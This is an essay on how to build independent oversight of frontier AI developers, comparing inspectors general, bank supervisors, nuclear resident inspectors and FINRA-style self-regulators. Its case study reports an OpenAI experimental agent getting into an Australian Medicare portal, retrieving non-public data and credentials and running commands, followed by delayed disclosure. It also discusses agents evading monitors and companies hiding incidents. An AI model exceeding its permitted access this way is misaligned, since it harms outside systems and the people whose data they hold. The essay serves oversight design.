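Random assignment would be harder with a handful of frontier developers than with 473 factories. If only three qualified auditors existed, a developer could guess fairly well which one it might get. But it could not choose its auditor, and the auditor would not owe the job to the developer. Each assignment would have to last a few years, because an auditor needs months to learn a developer's systems. A developer should also be able to object to a particular auditor, such as one working for a rival, as long as somebody else decided whether the objection was fair.

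Under a levy, an auditor's fee would not depend on the goodwill of the company it audits. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would pay the auditors from it. The FRONTIER Act would already charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, so Congress could extend that fee instead of creating a new one. Whoever controlled the fund would have power over the auditors. The White House budget office withheld money from the IGs' council in 2025, and it might do the same to a fund for AI auditors unless the law fixed the payments in advance.

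Congress could instead pay government staff, rather than private auditors, to do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry. It was commenting on a plan for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. Under that plan, a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. An understaffed CAISI would be more likely to miss deadlines, so an administration that wanted a weak check could leave posts empty, as has happened at several IG offices. Government assessors would be much less independent of the President than private auditors, though more independent of the developers.

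### Would an insurer be stricter?

LawAI prefers mandatory liability insurance. A developer would have to buy cover for the harm its models might cause, and the insurer would assess the risk before setting a price. The insurer would have more reason to be strict than an independent verification organization (IVO), because it would lose its own money if it was too lenient, whereas a lenient IVO would usually lose nothing until someone noticed.

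Refusing to provide insurance can be as effective as a ban. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to dock at nearly all the world's major oil terminals. When tankers carrying Iranian oil could not get insurance, they could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

Another LawAI article argues that insurers have good commercial reasons to reduce risk. Safer customers cost them less in claims, which lets them lower premiums and attract more customers. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and install devices that monitor driving. The article's author works for an AI insurance start-up and so has an interest in the conclusion. Car insurers have plenty of claims to learn from because crashes happen every day, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which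 to calculate a premium.

Some insurers would rather not cover AI. Tech Policy Press reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology seems too much of a "black box". If Congress made cover compulsory and nobody sold it, the requirement would shut developers down, so the government would probably have to provide the cover.

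Insurers also care only about losses they might have to pay. An insurer that has promised at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little reason to spend money preventing the larger one. This makes insurance more promising for frequent, moderate harms than for the rare disasters the FRONTIER Act is about. The developer would still choose its insurer, though at least the insurer would pay for some of its own mistakes.

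### Where would the auditors come from?

Whoever hires the auditors will have to compete with the developers for staff. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Those offers were exceptional, but no auditor could come close to them. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI, the AI auditing institute that Miles Brundage founded, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $460,000 per person per year for all expenses, including salaries. This is a comfortable budget for a non-profit but modest compared with what senior AI researchers earn.

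AVERI's funders include an AI insurance company and current and former employees of frontier developers, though no executives. Brundage said the employees "know where the bodies are buried" and would like more accountability. An insurer that wants audits before it sells cover has reason to support an auditing institute, but it also has a commercial interest in what the institute recommends.

Experienced auditors will often have worked for a developer or hope to. A former employee knows where to look for problems but may still have friends at the company or own shares in it. An auditor who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient. Similar moves happened at the rating agency Moody's, whose employees went on before 2008 to work at more than 60 of the companies it had rated. Sarbanes-Oxley addresses one version of this problem by barring an accounting firm from auditing a company if the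 company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on the company's audit as an employee of that firm within the previous year.

A similar rule for AI would have to cover researchers as well as executives, and the ban would have to be short, since a five-year ban could exclude most of the people able to do the work. Requiring auditors to sell their shares would exclude fewer qualified people, and selling is easier now that Anthropic's stock trades publicly.

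### The dispute over effective altruism

Political opponents have complained about evaluators' beliefs as well as their careers. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members began worrying about AI early. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out people at METR for close ties to the movement and to the companies they examine. A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR.

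METR responds that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who used to work for developers are well suited to evaluating models.

The marriage is the more serious concern, because it creates a personal tie to an organisation the investigator might have to criticise again. If OpenAI banned close personal relationships as Anthropic does, such a rule would presumably exclude the investigator from further work there. METR's point about timing fairly answers this concern for the first inquiry but not for the next one.

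Membership of a movement is harder to regulate. The two complaints also imply opposite biases, since an auditor who fears AI catastrophe would be expected to exaggerate the danger, while a friend of the company would be expected to play it down. The law requires Presidents to choose IGs for integrity and ability, without regard to party, and a licensing agency could choose AI auditors the same way. Requiring auditors to renounce effective altruism would exclude many of the people who have studied these risks longest, and would give each new administration a precedent for excluding auditors whose opinions it disliked.

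The suggested replacements also have conflicts of interest. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, but a rival would gain from an unfavorable report and from any secrets it learned during the review. A safer response to suspected bias would be to give the same evidence to a second team with different backgrounds and publish any disagreements between the two teams.

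## Are bank supervisors, nuclear inspectors or industry self-regulators a better model?

Federal officials have examined private banks since the 1860s and have worked from offices inside nuclear power plants since the 1970s. Their agencies can order a company to change what it is doing. No IG can do that, so bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors are better models for making companies change. An IG is more useful for checking whether supervisors are doing their job, which they sometimes fail to do. Several AI companies instead favour a regulator that the industry funds and helps to run.

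### How officials supervise a bank

Bank supervisors can ask questions without suspecting a crime. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a summary of a longer paper for the research organisation GovAI, Wills describes supervision as the power to collect private information from a company combined with discretion over what to do with it. Bank supervisors can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at all levels, evaluate a new product before its launch and require changes when they see a worrying pattern.

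The largest banks send supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisors meet the banks' executives regularly. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. A team mainly checks whether the bank has a sound process for managing its risks, and examines the underlying data when a question is especially important or the bank's account seems incomplete. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, tends to station staff in the largest ones, while British regulators tend to work from their own offices.

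Supervisors can also have the power to give orders and not use it. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but didn't do enough to make the bank fix them.

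### Would it work for AI developers?

Wills proposes a law that would forbid certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. This would in effect be a licensing requirement, so it would also ease the takings problem in *Cedar Point*.

Supervisors would begin by reading regular reports on a developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then ask for more information, sit in on internal meetings and look at how the company uses its unreleased models. At first they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

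The main argument for giving officials this much discretion is that nobody yet knows what the rules should be. A detailed rule about AI may be out of date within a year, and many of the worst risks are still uncertain. Supervisors can act on what they learn without waiting for a new law. But the same uncertainty would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether an AI supervisor had used its discretion well. Bank supervisors can estimate whether a bank's capital would survive a recession, and nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core, while AI has no agreed measure of this kind.

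Wills's paper anticipates several objections:

| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| Companies pay far more than the government, and supervisors may become too deferential | Offer recruits public service and real decision-making authority; design the agency carefully |
| The agency's remit will keep growing | Limit it to the most capable systems and the most serious risks |
| A supervisor holding developers' secrets is a target for hackers | Build strong protection against leaks and attacks |
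| Officials may act arbitrarily, and companies may not know how to comply | Start with informal guidance and escalate only when necessary |

These answers describe a good supervisor better than they explain how to get one. Capture is the most worrying of the four because discretion makes it hard to see. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much. One person he interviewed said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

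Regulators have developed some practical defences. They can move supervisors to a different company at least every five years, make them wait before taking a job in the industry, and examine one issue at several companies at once, which makes an unusually lenient team easier to spot. An AI supervisor could run these cross-company reviews quite cheaply because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

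### The inspectors who work at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear power plants and stations its own inspectors at every operating plant. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* dates the scheme to a trial in 1974. Resident inspectors walk through the plant to check its equipment, watch maintenance and safety tests, and read records of problems and how the company fixed them. They also respond to unexpected events and receive allegations. The NRC publishes the results in quarterly reports, whereas bank supervisors keep most of their findings confidential.

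Watching a test can reveal what the written result leaves out, such as whether staff repeated it until it passed. A resident inspector at an AI developer would also want to watch tests, but could do much of this remotely. Being on site would matter more for talking with staff and for seeing material too sensitive to leave the premises.

The NRC generally limits a resident inspector to seven years at one plant. Rotation breaks up friendships and brings in someone who has not grown used to old faults, but the plant loses an inspector who knows it well. Seven years is longer than Anthropic or xAI has existed, so an AI inspectorate would need a shorter limit.

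The inspection programme has had successes. In 2010 NRC inspectors concluded that the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska was not ready for a severe flood. The utility disagreed, but the NRC gave the fault its second most serious rating and the utility strengthened its defences. When the Missouri River flooded and surrounded the plant in June 2011, the reactor, already shut down for refuelling, stayed safe. Nobody can be sure that the old defences would have failed. The credit also belongs to NRC inspectors generally, not only to the resident inspectors.

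The best-known failure was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where boric acid leaking from the reactor ate a roughly football-sized hole in the steel lid of its pressure vessel. When workers found the hole in March 2002, only a steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure water at that spot. The GAO reported in 2004 that the NRC's resident inspectors at the plant had known about warning signs, including filters that kept clogging with boric acid and rust, but had not recognised their significance. Being on site let the inspectors see these signs, but they also needed specialists who could interpret them.

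### A resident team at an imaginary AI company

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has combined the two models in a fictional account of a company called Unicorn AI. A team of 10 to 12 federal examiners works inside Unicorn permanently, as Federal Reserve teams do at the largest banks. They can see internal test results, reports from staff who try to break the AI models, and records of who raised which concern with whom. The examiners, described in the scenario as "guests, not overseers", do not run the company, approve its research or sit in on product decisions.

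Because the examiners are there every day, they would notice if a safety evaluation that used to take six weeks suddenly took two. They would also make their own estimates of how much of Unicorn's research is done by AI without human review, and compare them with Unicorn's quarterly figures.

A separate team of specialists from a national laboratory tests each new model. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before using a model internally, and the testers have 30 days to finish. In the story, they find that the model is better at cyberattacks than Unicorn's own tests showed. The lead examiner sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to reply with a plan. Meanwhile, Unicorn's published safety framework requires it to stop using the model internally. The regulator reserves its emergency powers for severe and imminent dangers that the existing standards did not anticipate.

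Separating resident examiners from specialists is sensible after Davis-Besse. But the scenario barely tests the design, because Unicorn accepts the finding and fixes the problem within weeks. A real company might dispute the test or rewrite its framework. The scheme would also need many staff. Unicorn is the twelfth company in it, so giving every company a team would require roughly 120 to 144 resident examiners.

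The dispute also never becomes public. Confidentiality probably makes a company more willing to talk, but if the examiners had been too lenient with Unicorn, nobody outside would have known. An IG would have had to post an ordinary audit within three days.

### Should the people inside be officials at all?

Leicht would put private evaluators inside the developers instead of federal examiners. They would read the company's internal chat, eat in its cafeteria, look through logs and ask to speak to executives. Leicht gives four reasons for preferring them:

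- The government does not have enough people with the skills.
- Several departments are fighting over AI policy, and expertise built up in one of them could go to waste if another wins.
- Evaluators already know the developers' safety teams, who might stop talking if an official joined the conversation.
- Permanent access to a company is too intrusive for the government to exercise directly.

The first two reasons are persuasive, at least for now. The third is also a drawback, since evaluators on friendly terms with staff may go easy on them. Leicht accepts that social capture would remain a risk but expects evaluators to become tougher once the government requires developers to admit them, since a company could no longer punish criticism by withdrawing its invitation. Required access would probably remove that threat, but friendships and the prospect of future jobs would still influence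 evaluators. Leicht agrees that the government would have to oversee them.

The evaluators could not order developers to do anything. If they saw an imminent danger, they would call someone in government, and a White House official might then call the company. Leicht would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will pass one in time, and thinks developers would comply with an informal request for fear of what might happen if they refused. The plan therefore depends on officials staying interested, much as the GAO's team at the National Security Agency depended on requests from Congress.

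### A regulator that the industry pays for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerages fund it, and most have to belong to it to stay in business. It writes rules, inspects its members and punishes those who break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve the rules and can change them. A brokerage that loses a case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

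In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The industry would provide most of the money, and independent technical experts would sit on the board. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a stronger regulator, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from the start.

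Days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported in a story carried by Claims Journal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a FINRA-like AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House was reviewing the plan. Officials later circulated a draft executive order, but it has made little progress, judging by The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

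OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says that the body would have no government oversight and that the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

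Without that oversight, SAFA would have little in common with FINRA except how it is funded. An earlier Lawfare article made the same point about the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group that lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and a public supervisor. A developer that disliked one of SAFA's standards could presumably leave.

### Is FINRA worth copying?

FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. When FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG has some interest in finding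 bad brokers, because it advises law firms that bring securities cases, and one year is a short test, but the result is still not encouraging.

Thomas has tried to avoid these problems. Independent governors would outnumber industry ones by two or three, and a fee on companies that sell computing power would replace direct payments from developers. A federal agency could write a rule itself if the self-regulator did not produce an adequate one. The self-regulator could pay engineers around $1 million a year, which Congress would be very unlikely to pay civil servants. Thomas also argues that a private board is now better protected from politics than a federal commission, because *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the President dismiss commissioners but not a non-profit's directors.

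Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, replies that this is what is wrong with FINRA, because it enforces federal law but its officials were not appointed in the way the Constitution requires for officers of the United States. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made this argument in a court case about FINRA, but it is not settled law.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a more practical objection. When Congress gave stock exchanges wide powers to govern themselves in 1934, the SEC was supposed to stay in the background. Self-regulation left gaps, so Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975. A federal appeals court has also favored more SEC oversight, finding that FINRA probably cannot expel a member through a fast-track procedure before the SEC has reviewed the case. Each added check makes the private regulator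 more accountable but slower and more like a federal agency.

An AI version would face this dilemma immediately, because blocking a model could cost its developer billions of dollars. If a federal agency controlled by the President had to approve every such decision, the private board would be independent only in its less important work. Cato would therefore leave testing and technical standards to several specialised private bodies and have the government decide whether to punish a developer or stop a release. The FRONTIER Act divides the work between an IVO and the Secretary of Commerce in a similar way.

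*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) also proposes separating the functions, mainly because of funding. Developers could pay for shared testing equipment, but they should not fund decisions about what counts as "safe". They would also have to commit funding and access to internal models together, for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) accepts self-regulation as part of a larger system but not as a substitute for public oversight.

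### Reporting a fault and ordering a company to fix it

| Arrangement | Who looks inside | Who can order a change | What the public normally sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal IG | The IG's staff | The agency's head | Most reports, within days |
| Bank supervision | Federal examiners | The supervising agency | Formal orders, but few ordinary findings |
| Nuclear residents | NRC inspectors | The NRC | Quarterly inspection reports |
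| ARI's scenario | Federal examiners and testers | The federal regulator | Safety frameworks and industry-wide totals |
| Leicht's plan | Private evaluators | The government, if it chooses to act | Not settled |
| FINRA | FINRA's staff | FINRA, subject to the SEC | Rules and disciplinary decisions |

The objection to the IG model is correct about the most urgent cases. If a developer is about to release a dangerous model, a report to Congress may arrive too late, so somebody needs the power to block the release. Even in ordinary cases, executives have more reason to answer questions promptly when they come from an agency that can delay their product.

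But once a supervisor with the power to command has allowed a release, a later accident is partly its own failure, which gives it a reason to play down evidence that the decision was wrong. An IG who never approved the model has no such decision to defend. Congress barred IGs from running programmes for the same reason.

### Who checks the supervisor?

The Federal Reserve and the NRC both have IGs, who examine the officials who supervise banks and reactors. When a bank supervised by the Federal Reserve fails and costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount, the law requires the Federal Reserve's IG to find out why and to review the supervision. Six months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the IG reported that supervisors had not adapted their approach as the bank grew larger and more complex.

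The NRC's IG did something similar after Davis-Besse. In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks at reactors of that type and wanted inspections by the end of the year. The plant's owner asked to keep running until its next scheduled shutdown, and the NRC agreed to a compromise date in February 2002. The IG concluded that the NRC had agreed largely to spare the company expense, and that NRC staff were in effect demanding absolute proof of danger before they would shut a plant. A resident inspector would have found it very hard to publish those findings about the agency's leaders.

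These IGs have limits too. The Federal Reserve chooses its own, the President can dismiss the NRC's, and both reports came after the damage. FINRA is private, so no federal IG covers it directly, although the SEC's IG can examine how well the SEC oversees it. If SAFA answered to no federal agency, it would lack even that indirect check.

An AI supervisor might need this kind of scrutiny early. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division of the department. The request may have been harmless coordination, but it could also let the White House shape a finding before anyone else saw it.

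Suppose resident examiners warned the centre that a developer had cut a safety test from six weeks to two, and the centre did nothing. The developer would have little reason to raise the matter, and the examiners might fear for their jobs if they raised it. The Commerce Department's IG could ask for the messages and interview the staff to find out who had read the warning and what they did next, and could then tell Congress.

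## What would an adapted watchdog look like, and would it have caught a real incident?

One workable arrangement would combine an inspector inside each developer, a public auditor with a right of access to every developer, and a small office that publishes its own estimates of what AI can do. Nobody appears to have proposed this combination. It is an illustration, and others could reasonably choose different deadlines and staff numbers.

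In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. With the three adapted offices in place, the government could have learned of the breach about three and a half weeks sooner, but the offices probably would not have detected it any earlier.

### Powers and limits

None of the three offices could give a developer orders. That power would stay with a separate public authority, such as the Secretary of Commerce under the FRONTIER Act, so that no office would have to audit its own decisions.

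| | Inspector | Public auditor | Estimating office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Inside one developer | Executive branch | Congress |
| Powers | Read any record, interview staff, attend safety meetings, take confidential complaints | Demand records from any developer, test models, review the inspectors' work | Request data, run its own tests |
| Deadlines | Serious problems: to the board at once, to the authority within seven days. General report every six months | One audit of each developer a year, with 30 days for comments and a follow-up after six months | Estimates every six months, and a yearly check of past estimates |
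| May publish | A summary of each general report | Findings, without details that would help an attacker or a competitor | Estimates, methods and computer code, but no single developer's secrets |
| May not | Design safety tests, fix faults or approve releases | Give orders or issue licences | Compel anyone, recommend policy or declare a model safe |

An independent committee of the board would choose the inspector from a list kept by the authority, and a levy on developers would fund the inspector's salary. The board could dismiss the inspector only with a two-thirds vote, written reasons, 30 days' notice and the authority's consent. If the board failed to pass on a serious report within seven days, the inspector would send it directly.

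The seven-day letter needs one change, because when an AI agent breaks into someone's computer, the computer's owner most needs to know. The developer would have to warn anyone its models had harmed or intruded on within 72 hours of finding out, even before it had all the facts. The inspector would check that the developer had given these warnings.

Two lesser-known federal rules are also worth copying. According to the Congressional Research Service, IGs in the executive branch must list their agency's most serious management challenges every year, and the agency head must print that list unaltered in the agency's annual report. A similar list in a developer's annual report would reach its investors. The IG for the intelligence community must certify twice a year whether the office had "full and direct access to all information" relevant to its work. An inspector who declined to sign such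 a certificate would alert outsiders to a problem without revealing any secrets.

The public auditor belongs in the executive branch because forcing a private company to open its files is probably an executive power, but the President could then dismiss its head. A developer would have ten days to comply with a demand for records or ask a judge to narrow it, and would have to preserve the relevant logs in the meantime. The auditor would give its full findings to the authority and to committees of Congress.

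The auditor could also compare developers with one another, which no inspector could do. Congress gave IGs a similar power in 2016, when it exempted them from restrictions on matching computer records across agencies. If one developer's agents had learned to evade a common type of monitor, the auditor could check whether other developers' agents were doing the same.

### Has anyone called for an estimating office?

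Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to explain new technology to its members. It stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed the law that established it, so reviving the OTA would mainly take money. In 2019 House appropriators included $6 million in a spending bill to revive it, but the final law left the money out. The GAO expanded its technology assessment work the same year, which gave opponents of a revival a reasonable argument that Congress no longer needed a separate office.

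*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, made a closer proposal. It called for governments to measure the capabilities and effects of AI systems continuously instead of relying on what companies chose to publish. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so at least one developer's leadership has been sympathetic to the idea.

Neither the OTA nor Whittlestone and Clark's proposal quite fits. OTA studies set out policy options and often took more than a year. A study of AI agents that took that long would describe agents nobody used any more. Whittlestone and Clark focused mainly on measurement, but Congress would also want forecasts, such as how soon a publicly downloadable model will match today's best at finding software flaws.

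The estimating office would give a range for each forecast and, like the CBO, publish its methods and compare old forecasts with what happened. It would rely on public tests, its own experiments and industry totals from the public auditor. Those totals would need careful handling because, with only five or six frontier developers, a company could use its own figure to make a decent guess at a rival's.

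### How much would it cost?

One way to estimate the size of an inspector's office is to look at what federal agencies' IGs cost. These are approximate figures for fiscal 2024:

| IG's office | Its budget | Agency's spending or budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | $430 million | $1.7 trillion | 0.025% |
| NASA | $47.6 million | $24.9 billion | 0.19% |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $15.8 million | $944 million | 1.7% |

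Meta reported spending $43.9 billion on research and development in 2024. Applying the three shares to that figure gives:

- $43.9 billion × 0.025% = about $11 million a year
- $43.9 billion × 0.19% = about $83 million a year
- $43.9 billion × 1.7% = about $750 million a year.

The highest figure is nearly 70 times the lowest, so the ratio is a weak guide. Health and Human Services mostly pays for other people's medical care, and one auditor can review a programme worth billions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission mostly pays its own staff, so even a small IG's office takes up a large share of the budget. AI developers spend heavily on chips and electricity, but a doubling of chip prices would not double an inspector's work. Meta's figure also includes work on social networks and headsets.

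Counting staff is probably more useful. The budget that Miles Brundage's auditing institute was seeking works out at about $460,000 per person per year, including overheads. At that rate:

| Office | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at six developers | 6 × 40 | $110 million |
| Public auditor | 150 | $69 million |
| Estimating office | 50 | $23 million |
| Total | 440 | About $202 million |

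The staff numbers are guesses. The figure of 40 is higher than the 10 to 12 examiners in Americans for Responsible Innovation's scenario because an inspector would also investigate complaints and incidents. If the offices had to pay twice as much per person to compete with developers for staff, the total would be about $400 million.

Even that amount is small for this industry. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for past misbehaviour by its agents. That would come to over $180 million a year, nearly as much as the three offices together. Hiring enough qualified people would probably be harder than finding the money.

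### An agent goes looking for medical statistics

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental agent how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI intended the agent for internal use only, and it lacked the full safeguards of public products. The agent had trouble finding the answer.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, mostly from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system.

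| Date in Australia | Event | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | Still only OpenAI, because nobody had read the email |
| 11 September | The agency finds the email in a daily check of its inbox | The agency's security team |
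| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a weakness | More of the agency |
| About 19 September | News reaches the Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | Senior government |
| 23 September (New York time) | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia, and the news took nine more to reach the Prime Minister's office.

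Nobody has established publicly when OpenAI's leaders found out about the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an unsigned blog post that compiles press reports, says the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman earlier in September and later said Altman had not mentioned it. Altman may not have known about it.

People also disagree about whether the agent hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that archived versions of the portal's code directed visitors to a part of the system that required no login, so the agent may have simply followed the site's instructions. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reproduces a fuller account that OpenAI gave after Martin's article. In it, OpenAI said the model had run commands, retrieved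 internal files and credentials, and written files to the server. Those actions go well beyond reading a badly protected web page, although OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

### Would the inspector have found it sooner?

The inspector probably could not have shortened the first 54 days, because seven-day letters and employee complaints both depend on somebody noticing the breach. OpenAI was slow to notice even the much larger attack on Hugging Face in July, and it found the Medicare breach only because that attack prompted it to review older records.

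An audit before June might have helped. An inspector could have asked who was monitoring experimental agents with live internet access, and whether anyone would notice one trying to get around a block, though these questions are easier to think of in hindsight. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring, so an audit could have recommended improvements.

Outsiders may also have had a clue. Bot Mutiny reports that the research lab Transluce linked OpenAI to groups of agents that had probed the Institute of Health and Welfare's site in May and June. If Transluce had noticed this at the time and known whom to call, the public auditor could have demanded the matching logs from OpenAI. It is still unclear whether those agents were connected to the Medicare breach.

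### The 29 days when only OpenAI knew

The inspector would have made the most difference after 12 August. With access to the security team's records, the inspector could have seen the entry that day and told the board. The 72-hour rule would have required OpenAI to warn Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days before it did. The seven-day letter would have reached the American authority by 19 August, and it could have called its Australian counterpart.

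This assumes that the inspector thought the breach was serious enough to report. A rule limited to catastrophic risks, as the FRONTIER Act defines them, might not cover a breach of a statistics portal. OpenAI said the activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare had not met its own disclosure thresholds, because the agents seemed to have retrieved only public data, but it has not explained what those thresholds are. An inspector could have read them in advance and told the board if they were too high.

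OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". That is a respectable reason, since a hasty warning can be wrong, but the wait did not produce a reliable account. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, it said the model had retrieved some. OpenAI may have learned more in between, in which case it might as well have sent an incomplete warning in August. Kwon himself told the committee it was "better to inform even with partial information".

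An employee complaint would have mattered less. Members of the security team knew about the breach by 12 August, and any of them could have told the inspector in confidence, but no evidence has emerged that any of them objected to the delay. An inspector who could already read the records would have needed a tip only if managers had kept the breach out of those records.

A right to records would also have helped. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research finished their visits to OpenAI days after the security team recorded the Medicare breach, but their agreement only covered a period starting about a week after the breach happened. An auditor who did not need the company's agreement could have examined records from 18 June as soon as there was reason to.

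The same right could have helped settle what the agent did. As of late September, according to Martin, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. The public auditor could have read them and published a finding on whether the agent had evaded a block or had not been blocked at all.

Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident*, considers the late disclosure more troubling than the breach. This seems right, because the agent did limited harm, while the agency had no chance to fix the weakness before somebody with worse intentions could find it. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

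Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and is checking its agents' activity back to November 2025. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that Anthropic would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner". Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting, so a 72-hour rule might meet less resistance than the rest of the design.

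### The nine days inside the Australian government

No office at OpenAI could have made Services Australia read OpenAI's email sooner. OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The agency found the email on a Friday, began testing for the weakness on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

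An official channel might have saved about a week. If the American authority had called Australia's national cybersecurity officials, they would have heard on the first day instead of the ninth. The design would need a list of such contacts for nearly every country, since a developer's agents might do damage in almost any of them. OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide by October.

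### If managers hide a problem

OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach. A company that wanted to hide a breach could leave it out of the incident records, describe it as a harmless test result, or have its lawyers handle it and claim privilege. The inspector would then find nothing wrong in the records.

The public auditor could look for hidden incidents by checking raw logs at random, but the numbers are discouraging. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs. Suppose that one run in a million contained a breach and the auditor picked 10,000 at random. The chance of finding at least one breach would be:

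1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

Automated searches can cover far more runs, and OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated processors for its own search. An auditor could require a developer to run such a search on the developer's own machines, and could plant a few fake breaches to test whether the search finds them. This would catch a careless developer more reliably than a dishonest one, which could tamper with the logs before the search began.

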